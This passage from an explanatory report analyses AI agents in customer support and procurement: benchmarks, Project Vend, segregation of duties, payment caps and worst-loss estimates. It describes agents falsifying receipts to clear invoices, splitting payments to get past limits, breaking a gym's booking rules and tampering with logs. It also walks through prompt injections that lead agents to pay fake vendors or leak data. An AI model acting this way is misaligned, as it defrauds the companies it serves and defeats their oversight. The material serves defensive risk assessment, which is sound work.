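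The theft also shows the danger of giving a supplier standing access. Even a customer that set up its staff accounts carefully depended on how Salesloft stored the tokens. Tokens with narrower permissions would have limited what the attackers could take. So would tokens that expired sooner, unless the attackers could renew them.

### How often agents handle a case correctly

Most customer-service errors involve no attacker, and researchers have built tests to estimate how often agents make such errors. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the support desks of a retailer and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the result the policy requires and whether the agent gave the customer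 any information the task called for.

The test measures consistency as well as average success. Its consistency measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all k separate attempts, averaged over all tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would complete a given task eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). Consistency matters to a company because thousands of customers will bring the same kind of problem. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

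Scores have since risen sharply. A successor, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telephone company whose customers must do some of the work themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. In late 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 98.7% on the telephone tasks and 82.0% on the retail tasks for GPT-5.2. Anthropic reported 98.2% and 88.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are the developers' own figures, and both models now have successors that may do better. Both models scored lower on the retail tasks, so a score from one kind of support work may not hold for another.

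A support agent can fail a benchmark task without doing harm. In one task Anthropic described, an airline customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the policy did not allow. Opus 4.5 found that the policy did allow an upgrade to a better cabin, after which the customer could change the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure because its designers had expected a refusal. The customer would have been pleased, but the airline might have considered it an unintended loophole.

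The scoring can also overstate an agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks, because in many of them the correct response left the database unchanged. Checking the final database also doesn't reveal whether an agent read more records than it needed. An agent could open fifty customers' records, correct the right one and receive full marks.

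The CRMArena tests come closer to measuring what an agent discloses. Researchers at Salesforce built them on a copy of the company's software filled with invented records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 19 types of task in sales, service and pricing. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when one message contained everything they needed, but about 35% when they had to ask the user for missing details.

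The agents did worst on confidentiality. They almost never refused when users asked for information they should have withheld, such as another customer's details. Telling the agents to protect confidential data helped, but often made them worse at their other tasks. The result is more credible because Salesforce sells agents and had little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

Newer models are probably better at protecting data, though GPT-6 Astra still leaked data in some of OpenAI's workplace tests. A company can't use those results to predict leaks at its own support desk, where most customers ask only about themselves. High scores on τ²-bench are also weak evidence of resistance to attack, because its simulated customers don't try to steal accounts.

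### Which changes an agent can safely make alone

There is a good case for letting support agents change records. A customer who has moved wants her address corrected immediately, and an agent that can only pass on the request is little more useful to her than a web form. Human staff are not a perfect safeguard either, since criminals have long talked help desks into resetting passwords. An agent may apply the rules more consistently than a tired employee.

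A trick that works on a support agent may be easier to reuse than one that works on a human employee. It may work at any hour and for everyone who learns of it, as one did on Instagram for several weeks, while a thief who deceives one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more careful. The company therefore has more reason to put a firm check on the changes a thief would want.

OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent changes records or contacts customers. The check can be automated and limited to certain fields, since requiring a person to approve every edit would remove much of the agent's benefit. An agent could add notes and update a case's status freely if those fields trigger nothing important. For a refund, the payment system could confirm that the order exists and that the customer paid for it and hasn't already received a refund.

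A new email address or phone number needs more care because the company may later use it to decide who owns the account. The simplest protection is to ask for confirmation through the old address or number before the change takes effect. Customers who have lost access to the old one will need another way to prove who they are, perhaps with help from staff. This will delay some customers, but a delay is better than giving their accounts to an impostor.

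## Procurement agents with access to vendor and payment systems

A procurement agent that changes a supplier's bank details can send the next payment to a thief, much as a support agent can give away an account by changing an email address. Finance departments have long guarded against this kind of loss by dividing each purchase among several people and comparing the documents those people produce. These safeguards offer little protection if one agent performs every step.

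### From request to payment

Take the request for forty laptops, at an invented price of $1,000 each. Companies differ in the details, but a purchase like this usually goes through seven steps:

1. An employee asks for the laptops and a manager approves the spending.
2. If the supplier is new, someone checks that it is a real business and creates a vendor record with its address, tax number and bank details.
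3. A buyer compares quotes from several suppliers and chooses one.
4. The buyer issues a purchase order that states the quantity and price.
5. The warehouse counts the laptops when they arrive and records a receipt.
6. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts team decides whether to approve it.
7. The finance team releases the payment.

The payment system usually takes the bank account from the vendor record rather than from the invoice. This protects the company against forged invoices, but one change to the account in that record redirects every later payment meant for the supplier.

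Before approving an invoice, the accounts team compares it with the order and the receipt, a check called the three-way match. If the supplier bills for 40 laptops and the warehouse counted 38, the invoice fails the match and nobody pays it until someone explains the difference. An invoice for $1,100 a laptop would also fail if the order price was $1,000. Accounting software can make the comparison automatically.

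Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice only tests whether the three documents agree. It can't detect a price that was too high when the buyer accepted it, or laptops that arrived broken in sealed boxes. It is useful because the documents come from people with different interests, who would have to work together to falsify all three.

Segregation of duties is an accounting rule that no single actor may carry out every step of a transaction. A dishonest buyer can place an order with a friend's company, but he also needs the warehouse to record a delivery that never came and the finance team to pay for it. A second person who looks at the purchase also catches honest mistakes, because they haven't made the first person's assumptions.

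### When one account holds several steps

Suppose a company lets an agent handle the whole purchasing process through one account. An email with a quote for docking stations contains injected text that tells the agent to register the sender as a vendor and pay its invoice promptly. The agent registers the vendor, creates a purchase order for forty docking stations at $120 each, records a delivery and pays the invoice for $4,800. The order and delivery record match the invoice because the agent wrote them to fit it. The accounts show a complete and correct purchase, but no docking stations arrive.

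An agent can use the same account to defeat the match even when there is no attacker. If the laptop supplier delivers 38 laptops and bills for 40, the mismatch blocks an invoice that the agent is supposed to clear. An agent that can edit receipts may change the 38 to 40, and the company then pays $2,000 for two laptops it never received.

A company can prevent both outcomes by making sure that no agent account holds both permissions in any of these pairs:

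| Permissions to keep apart | What an account with both could do |
|---|---|
| Creating a vendor and approving its invoice | Pay a company that has supplied nothing |
| Changing bank details and releasing payment | Send a real supplier's money to a stranger |
| Raising a purchase order and approving it | Commit the company to a purchase nobody wanted |
| Placing an order and recording its receipt | Make the company pay for goods that never came |
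| Editing a receipt and approving the invoice | Hide a short delivery |
| Releasing payments and changing payment limits | Remove the cap on its own spending |
| Releasing payments and checking them against the bank statement | Hide a wrong payment from the people who would look for it |

An agent can also gain two permissions that should be kept separate, such as requesting and approving a payment, without being assigned both directly. Some managers approve payments by clicking a link in an email, so an agent with access to a manager's mailbox may be able to approve its own requests. Two agents with different names may also log in through the same service account and share its permissions. The company therefore has to check for these combinations across everything the agent can access, including any credentials it can find, because its role in the accounting software may show only one of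 the two permissions.

### A renewal that nobody authorised

In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing subscription. The agent can cause problems without falsifying anything. The vendor and the amount would both pass the payment system's checks, but those checks don't cover the new contract.

OpenAI places the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. A single payment can also be smaller than the company's total commitment. A hypothetical three-year contract at $4,000 a month would commit the company to $144,000, although each payment would be below a $5,000 limit.

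A three-way match might stop the renewal if the company pays only invoices backed by a purchase order for the new period. It would not help if the company exempts small recurring bills from matching, or if the agent can create the missing order itself. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment, while routine invoices go through as before.

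The approval request has to show what the company is committing to. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination as well as the name of a familiar service. A manager will probably approve a request that reads "payment to the document-signing supplier", but is more likely to ask who wanted it if it reads "new three-year contract, $144,000".

### A limit on each payment

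OpenAI advises companies to enforce payment limits in the payment system itself. This stops an agent from exceeding a limit even if it reasons that it should, but a limit on each payment does not restrict the total. An agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time, with no daily limit, can spend $1,000,000 in 200 payments, which would take three hours and 20 minutes at one payment a minute.

A limit of $5,000 per payment may have worked well for an employee who handled a dozen invoices a day, because colleagues would have noticed if that number had risen to 200. An agent can make 200 payments overnight. It can also bypass the limit without any harmful intent, for example by paying an $18,000 invoice in four instalments of $4,500 because the full payment failed.

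A daily limit of $20,000 would stop the agent after four payments of $5,000. But the agent could still pay out $1,000,000 over 50 days, so the limit only helps if someone looks at the payments in the meantime. A separate cap on payments to any one vendor would catch the split invoice, and a lower cap for new vendors or recently changed bank accounts would reduce the loss from fraud.

### The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance

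On 1 May 2026, CISA and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance released guidance on agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It includes an example in which an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews the permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.

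Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises one of the procurement agent's low-risk tools and inherits the agent's privileges. This lets the attacker alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted identity.

The agencies label this a "scenario example" and name no organisation or sum. It is evidence that security agencies worry about this kind of attack, but not that anyone has lost money this way. Its most useful detail is that the attacker gets in through a minor tool, so a company that vets only the model and the payment system could miss the weakness.

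The guidance also applies segregation of duties to agents. It recommends separate agents for different functions, such as a "Reader" that takes in information and an "Actuator" that acts. A company could let one agent read suppliers' emails and pass only a vendor number, an order number and an amount to a second agent that prepares payments. The second agent would then never see a supplier's text, although the first could still pass on a wrong amount.

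The guidance suggests that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by another agent is much cheaper than approval by a person, but an experiment at Anthropic gives reason to doubt how much protection it adds.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, began an experiment by letting an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money over time, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

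Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The agent, Claudius, had a CRM, a web browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The experiment therefore tested the agent's commercial judgement but not what it would do with direct access to money.

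Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, and notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

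A contract for onions shows the problem with an approver like that. An employee asked Claudius to fix a price in the autumn for onions he would buy in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. As with the subscription renewal, the problem was the commitment rather than the trivial amount, and an approver running on the same model did not catch it.

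Claudius was also bad at working out who had authority over it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, employees convinced it without evidence that one of them, Mihir, had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in. Someone might try the same thing to get a fraudulent invoice paid, so the list of people who can approve payments should be kept where the agent can't change it.

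The losses were small because the shop was small. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports losses of more than $1,000 across offices and newsrooms. Anthropic had given Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found several ways to get free goods. Much of this was deliberate testing by people who enjoyed it, so the figure doesn't indicate how much an ordinary office shop would lose.

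Anthropic had more success with a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Several newer models have since been released, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

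### A simulated market with dishonest suppliers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents deal with hundreds of suppliers, which a shop with a few dozen products can't show. It simulates a market using data from Alibaba's Chinese shopping platforms. Each agent started with ¥100,000 and ran up to four online stores for a simulated year. It bought stock by negotiating with 576 suppliers, of whom 152 were fraudulent.

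Fan and colleagues tested 18 models, with five runs each. The suppliers' prices and decisions followed fixed rules, and a language model only put them into words. An agent therefore couldn't talk a supplier into selling below its minimum, and differences in results came mainly from the agents.

Some of the fraudulent suppliers cheated during the negotiation by charging inflated prices, selling memberships or promising discounts that never came. Others quoted normal prices and then delivered only 60% to 70% of the goods, or sent defective stock. The share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Since these suppliers made up about 26% of the market, even the worst model did somewhat better than an agent that spread its money evenly across all suppliers.

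An agent's profit did not show whether it avoided fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol turned its ¥100,000 into an average of about ¥1.43 million, more than any other model, but sent 18.48% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers. All the agents contacted dishonest suppliers about as often as chance would predict, but Opus 4.7 then ordered from 4.0% of the dishonest suppliers it contacted, compared with 31.7% for Sol.

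Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers, and short deliveries came next. Membership scams succeeded only three times in the study. The agents often failed to learn from a bad purchase, and 943 of their 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers involved a supplier and product they dealt with more than once. The simulation made this hard to avoid because it mixed stock from different suppliers and never identified the supplier of returned goods.

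Ordinary purchasing controls would have prevented some of these losses. In the simulation, agents paid in full as soon as they agreed a price, before anything arrived. A company that paid only after a three-way match of order, receipt and invoice would have caught the short deliveries. It would also have needed to inspect the goods to find the defective ones. The match would not have caught an inflated price, because the order would show the same price as the invoice.

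Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy without any theft, mostly because the agent bought stock it couldn't sell. On 66 of the 177 days when an agent's bank account was overdrawn, the agent had enough money in its sales platform wallet to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it.

The results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how much a company would lose. Real markets probably contain far fewer dishonest suppliers than the test did, and for 15 of the 18 models, the share lost to fraud varied between runs by more than its average. Alibaba's researchers also included their own Qwen models, but Qwen3.5-Plus came last, which suggests that they did not design the test to favor Qwen.

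### Negotiations between agents

An agent can also lose money by agreeing to a bad price, without exceeding its permissions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Among the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations produced a contract that lost one party money, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. The prompts gave the agents the formulas for calculating their profit, so missing information about the rules can't explain the failures. Liang and Xu conclude that companies using weaker models need an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent can accept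 it.

The strongest models avoided loss-making contracts but did not always get good terms. When agents from the same provider negotiated with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The prompts had an even larger effect. Instructions about how patient each side should be explained about 90% of the variation in how the gains were divided in the experiment. The way an employee sets up a purchasing agent may therefore affect prices more than the choice of model does.

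In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu cite, employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings, and stronger models paid less when buying and got more when selling than weaker ones. A supplier with a better agent could gain a similar advantage over a company. The company's records would look normal, so it could detect the loss only by comparing the price with other quotes or past prices.

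Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that a company would normally add. Their 19.2% figure is for weak models without those controls, and a company that has the controls should do better.

### Losses in practice, and ordinary invoice fraud

Documented losses from deployed procurement agents are scarce. The invoice agent is a hypothetical example from a company that sells agents, and the Five Eyes scenario is a hypothetical example from government agencies. Project Vend involved real goods and money but was an experiment, and the studies by Fan and colleagues and by Liang and Xu were simulations.

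Agents that make transactions have caused real incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report about an assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The gym lost little, but an agent trying to get a delivery slot or a discount could do something similar in a supplier's system.

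The shortage of documented losses is weak evidence of safety. Few organisations in the McKinsey survey were scaling agents in supply chain work, and a company that pays a false invoice has little reason to publicise it. Some large companies do use such agents. Liang and Xu, citing Pactum's own website, write that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. This doesn't show that companies let agents release money, which requires much more access than negotiating a contract.

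Ordinary invoice fraud is a good guide to what thieves will try against procurement agents. A thief writes to the company posing as a real supplier, gives new bank details and waits for the next invoice to fall due. An employee updates the vendor record, and the finance team pays a genuine invoice into the thief's account. The three-way match between order, delivery and invoice doesn't catch the fraud because all three are real.

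An agent might handle that letter better than a busy employee. It can compare every message with years of earlier correspondence, and the simulated membership scams failed, which suggests that current models already resist some crude approaches. But an agent may follow hidden text that an employee would never see, and it wouldn't recognize the voice of the supplier's bookkeeper. A letter that deceives an agent at one company may also deceive it at every other company that uses the same agent. Liang and Xu measured their agents against a theoretical ideal, and Fan and colleagues compared models with one another, so neither study shows whether an agent would lose more than the employee it replaces.

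The best protection against fraudulent changes to a supplier's bank details is for an employee to call the supplier before the new details take effect, using a number the company already has, not one from the message requesting the change. An agent can prepare the change and flag it for checking, but the payment system should block payments to the new account until the employee has confirmed it.

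## Estimating the worst loss an agent could cause

A company can estimate the worst loss from an agent before deploying it, even though nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do. The estimate depends on how much the agent can reach, how fast it can act and how long people take to stop it, all of which the company can measure or change. The company doesn't need to know how often the agent will fail, which is much harder to find out.

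### An assessment in five steps

These steps build on the questions that OpenAI suggests for comparing deployments:

1. List every permission the agent can exercise, including those that come with credentials it could find.
2. Find out who can write the text the agent reads, and trace what the agent could do after reading it.
3. Name the worst effect the agent can complete before a person or an independent system has to make another decision.
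4. Rate how far anyone could reverse that effect and how long it would take somebody to notice it.
5. Estimate the loss without controls, then again with the controls the company enforces.

The list of permissions has to cover more than the agent's settings. At PocketOS, a list based on the settings alone would have missed the token the agent used to delete the database.

The estimate should also include permissions the agent has but doesn't use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares them to unused credit lines. Banking rules count part of a borrower's unused credit as money at risk because the borrower may draw on it in a crisis. Similarly, an attacker may use permissions that the agent has never needed.

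Assessors should describe the worst effect as a specific event, such as "the agent changes the email address on every customer account". They will miss some of the worst effects unless they consider several permissions together. For example, OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can get around controls on its other tools.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four groups by how reversible they are. Some change nothing, such as reading a manual. Others can be undone exactly, such as an edit to a file under version control. A third group can be put right only at a cost, such as a mistaken payment that a company has to recover. The last group has no remedy, such as disclosing a customer's messages to a stranger. The paper points out that a better model or prompt can't remove the harm an action has already done.

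The time to detection should include all the time until the agent can do no more harm. OpenAI notes that a token may still work in another service after a task is ended, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. An alert that reaches an employee after two minutes is not much use if she needs another hour to find out how to switch the agent off.

The company should keep both loss estimates, with and without controls, because the one without shows how much depends on the controls. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, an assessment method that nobody has yet tested in practice. It rates the possible consequences before counting any control, so an agent that can reach the whole customer database gets the strictest checks however strong the company's controls are. *R-BED* also counts a control only if there is evidence that it works, and requires that limits on an agent's authority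 operate outside the model.

Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful messages and a human reviewer misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of harmful messages get past both (20% × 10%). But the share is 10% if the filter also misses every message the reviewer misses. Srivastava recommends using the higher figure unless someone has shown that the controls fail independently.

### A support agent, worked through

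Suppose a support agent can reach N customer records, changes r records a minute and works for T minutes before somebody stops it. The number of records it affects is

min(N, r × T)

which means the smaller of N and r × T. The agent can't damage more records than it can reach, or more than it has time to change.

The figures in this example are invented. The agent can access 200,000 records and make 500 edits a minute, staff take 20 minutes to stop it, and each wrong record costs $4 to repair. The agent can make 10,000 edits before staff stop it, so the worst loss is $40,000. If the CRM limits the agent to 50 edits an hour, the agent can change only about 17 records, and the worst loss falls to about $68.

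The company can estimate a yearly figure from these losses by assuming a failure rate. If the agent handles 480,000 tasks a year and fails in one of every 100,000, it fails 4.8 times a year on average. The expected yearly loss is then $192,000 without the cap and about $326 with it. Both figures treat every failure as the worst possible one, but most would probably affect a single record.

The cap reduces the loss by a factor of almost 600 without making the agent any more reliable. But the result depends on how the cap works and how quickly staff react:

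| Cap on edits | Time until staff stop the agent | Records changed | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 10,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 an hour, evenly spaced | 20 minutes | About 17 | $68 |
| 50 an hour, in any pattern | 20 minutes | 50 | $200 |
| 200 an hour, evenly spaced | 20 minutes | About 67 | $268 |
| None | 60 hours (a weekend) | 200,000 | $800,000 |
| 50 an hour | 60 hours (a weekend) | 3,000 | $12,000 |

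The figure of 17 records assumes that the CRM spaces the edits evenly. If the CRM only counts edits and resets the count each hour, the agent could make all 50 in the first minute, or 100 if it started just before a reset.

A cap can also make a failure harder to notice. Staff would probably spot 10,000 changed addresses sooner than 17, because many more customers would complain. Meta took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers. If this agent made 50 wrong edits an hour for 44 days, it would change 52,800 records, and repairs would cost $211,200. A cap therefore works best when staff regularly check a sample of edits.

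The formula works better for edits than for disclosures. An agent that can export the customer list in one request can reach all N records in seconds, so faster detection hardly reduces the loss. The cost per record also has to include more than repairs, such as legal settlements. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for agents, uses the $575 million settlement after Equifax's 2017 data breach as a reference point for large privacy losses. A company should therefore estimate disclosure losses separately, assuming that the agent exposes every record it can read unless something limits the size of each request.

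For a procurement agent, the company can count dollars instead of records. An agent that can pay out $20,000 a day can lose up to $100,000 if somebody reviews the payments after five days, provided the account holds that much. For a coding agent that can delete a database with one command, as at PocketOS, the loss depends on how much data the company can recover and how long it has to work without the data, regardless of the agent's speed.

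### Why the failure rate can't carry the assessment

The expected loss of $192,000 a year depends on a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is too low for a company to establish with ordinary testing. Suppose the company runs 1,000 test tasks and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the bound is three divided by the number of tests.

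At 3 failures in 1,000 tasks, the agent would fail up to 1,440 times a year, or about four times a day. At one in 100,000, it would fail about five times a year. The test results are consistent with either rate. The company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 100,000, and a single failure among them would raise the bound.

If each of those 1,440 failures cost $40,000, the yearly loss would be $57.6 million. The company would stop the agent long before the last failure, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how little we can conclude from the tests about an agent without a cap. With the evenly spaced cap, 1,440 failures would cost about $98,000, a serious loss but one that many companies could survive.

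The bound of 3 in 1,000 also assumes that each test is independent and resembles the agent's real work. A thousand variations on the same polite request for a new address provide much less evidence than a thousand different cases. In Srivastava's method, a major change to the model can also invalidate earlier test results, whereas a cap in the CRM works the same way whichever model makes the edits.

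Testing a control is easier than testing an agent for rare failures, because testers can force the dangerous action instead of waiting for it. Srivastava gives an invented example of a support agent that can issue refunds. A planted note gets the agent to request a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 trials. Testers then send over-limit requests directly to the payment system to see whether it blocks them.

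The payment system blocks all 25 requests in the first round, but the failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% threshold the company had set. After engineers add a separate authorization check, an independent team makes 60 attempts and none succeeds, which lowers the upper bound to 6.0%. (These bounds are slightly higher than the rule of thumb gives because they come from two-sided intervals.) The agent may then handle 5% of support tickets for 30 days, but not go into general use.

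Even 6% would be a poor result for a control that guards large payments. A payment limit is a short piece of ordinary code, so engineers can read it to check that it has no exceptions, which they can't do with a language model. This is the main reason to base the assessment on enforced limits. Engineers should still test those limits, since Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on a missing check in ordinary code.

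### When copies of an agent fail together

A company may run many copies of the same agent, and they are likely to share weaknesses because they use the same model and instructions. An average of 4.8 failures a year could mean one every few months or 48 in one afternoon once every ten years. The expected loss is the same, but a company that can afford the separate failures may not survive 48 at once.

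Suppose 20 copies of the support agent start making wrong edits after a faulty update. Without a cap, each changes 10,000 records in 20 minutes, so together they can change all 200,000. Capping each copy at 50 evenly spaced edits an hour would reduce the total to about 333 records in the same 20 minutes. Applying that cap to all the copies combined would reduce it to about 17, but might be too restrictive for ordinary work.

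Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with 50 procurement agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 on a purchase, and the company would tolerate a total unrecoverable loss of $250,000. A supplier's price alert made every agent more likely to buy at the same time. Each purchase was within the agent's own limit, but the combined exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the tolerance.

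The simulation assumed that agents would react alike, so Mohammadi looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one, AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction included the same kind of outward action, such as sending or deleting something. The categories were broad, so some of the agreement may reflect what the users had asked for. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a second copy of an agent would resist an attack that has worked on the first.

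Recovery can fail at the same time as the agents. In the simulation, the company normally recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average. When the shared trigger cut this to 25%, a control that priced each purchase separately let the total loss exceed the tolerance in 59% of runs. Real companies could face a similar problem if many buyers tried to cancel orders with the same supplier on the same day. An assessment that calls an action "reversible" should also consider whether the company could reverse hundreds of such actions at once.

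### Attackers choose the moment

A failure rate from ordinary work is a poor guide to the risk from attacks. Srivastava points out that the number of attempted attacks changes with the system and its controls. An agent that gains the power to issue refunds becomes a more attractive target, so its past failure rate may understate the new risk even if the model hasn't changed.

Attackers can also delay detection, for example by starting on a Friday evening, when nobody will look at the CRM until Monday. OWASP describes a planted email that makes an agent send out sensitive information and then delete that email. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* warns that a capable attacker may suppress logs and race the people trying to repair the damage, so a large attack may also be unusually hard to contain.

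The estimate should therefore use the longest reasonably likely delay, such as a holiday weekend, rather than the average response time during office hours. It should also assume the agent can interfere with any log or alarm it has permission to change. In the worked example with the 50-edit cap, a weekend without monitoring raises the loss from $68 to $12,000. Automatically pausing the agent when nobody is on duty would avoid most of that increase, but customers would then have to wait for help.

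### Permissions that are harmless apart

Agents that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a support agent reads customers' messages and writes case notes, but can't pay anyone. A refund agent reads the notes and issues payments, but never sees a customer's message. If a message contains a planted instruction and the support agent copies it into a note, the instruction reaches an agent that can issue payments. Reviewers who check each agent's permissions separately would not find this problem.

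Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations. The method arranges a company's systems in a tree, with divisions at the top and individual resources at the bottom. Two permissions are far apart if the smallest branch that contains both is high up the tree. Each level up multiplies the distance by four, and sensitive resources can as much as double it.

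Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, but only when their permissions are far enough apart. Each agent's effective reach includes everything that agents further along the arrows can do. This is deliberately cautious, because an agent that can influence another can't necessarily control it.

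In one of Parisel's examples, one agent submits evidence to a review queue, and a second reads it and decides whether to release a restricted item to the first. The first agent works only with finance systems, while the second can also read an engineering policy. The company allows a single agent's permissions to be up to 0.5 apart on Parisel's scale. The second agent's are at most 0.21875 apart and the first agent's are closer together, so each agent passes on its own. The method flags the pair because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request. This extends segregation of duties to agents that hold separate permissions but affect each other's decisions.

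The distances don't measure loss. Reading a database and deleting it are zero distance apart because both actions involve the same resource, and Parisel acknowledges that the method leaves out financial loss and the severity of each operation. The method also requires an accurate map of the company's systems, which many companies don't have. Nobody has tested whether it finds real problems without raising too many false alarms. A company with only a few agents can still draw the arrows by hand and ask what each chain of agents could do.

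Parkinson and colleagues propose a related rule for a single agent. An agent that has read text from strangers is marked for the rest of the session, even after it loses access to the text, because the text may still be in its memory. A marked agent can't have both access to sensitive data and an outward channel. The mark passes to any helper agents it starts, but not to an unrelated agent that receives its information, a gap that Parisel's arrows cover.

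In an example from OWASP, an attacker compromises a minor agent that reports a warehouse's stock and makes it report a false shortage. A central planning agent trusts the report and orders other warehouses to send their own stock, which creates real shortages elsewhere. The reporting agent doesn't need to send the planning agent any instructions. It needs only permission to write a number, so its list of permissions looks almost harmless.

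### Expected loss, risk scores and fixed limits

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a common method for expressing security risks in money. It estimates how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then combines the two. Srivastava uses a similar calculation for AI systems, multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure causes harm despite the controls, and the average size of the harm.

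For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority to make changes, and the number of later steps a failure affects before someone catches it. The book calls this a conceptual expression. It is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a formula, because authority has no agreed unit and two analysts could get very different answers for the same agent.

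Expected loss helps a company compare an agent's risks with its benefits or with the price of a control. But expected loss can be small even when a disaster is possible, so Srivastava also asks for a stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. Estimating it doesn't require a probability. The $800,000 loss over a weekend is an example. Statistics about the worst 1% or 5% of outcomes require a reliable record of losses, which companies don't yet have for most agents.

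Scoring schemes rate risk in points instead of money. OWASP runs one for agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates its latest version to 19 March. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used the earlier version 0.5 to score threats to a protocol for payments by agents. Version 0.5 averages a flaw's ordinary severity score on CVSS, the 10-point scale used for ForcedLeak, with a second score out of ten for features of the agent such as autonomy, tool use, memory and planning. It then adjusts the result for how mature the threat is and what protections exist.

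Averaging the severity and agentic scores can hide a serious problem. A flaw that scores 10 for severity in an agent that scores 2 for its agentic features would get a 6 before adjustments. None of the ten agentic features in version 0.5 measures how many records the agent can reach or how long detection would take, so a support agent with access to 200 customer records could score the same as one with access to 200,000. Newer versions may handle this differently.

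*Recursive Governance* (2026) accounts better for the worst case by giving each agent an impact score from 1 to 10, based on the maximum harm a wrong output could cause, and an autonomy score from 1 to 5. An agent that only looks up information gets an impact score of 1, while one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets a 10. A business manager proposes the rating, and the company's chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it, which makes it harder to understate the risk to get a project approved.

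Scores are a quick way to decide which of a hundred agents to examine first. They are much less useful for deciding how much access to grant, because a manager can't tell from a score of 7 what the company could lose or whether halving a payment limit would help.

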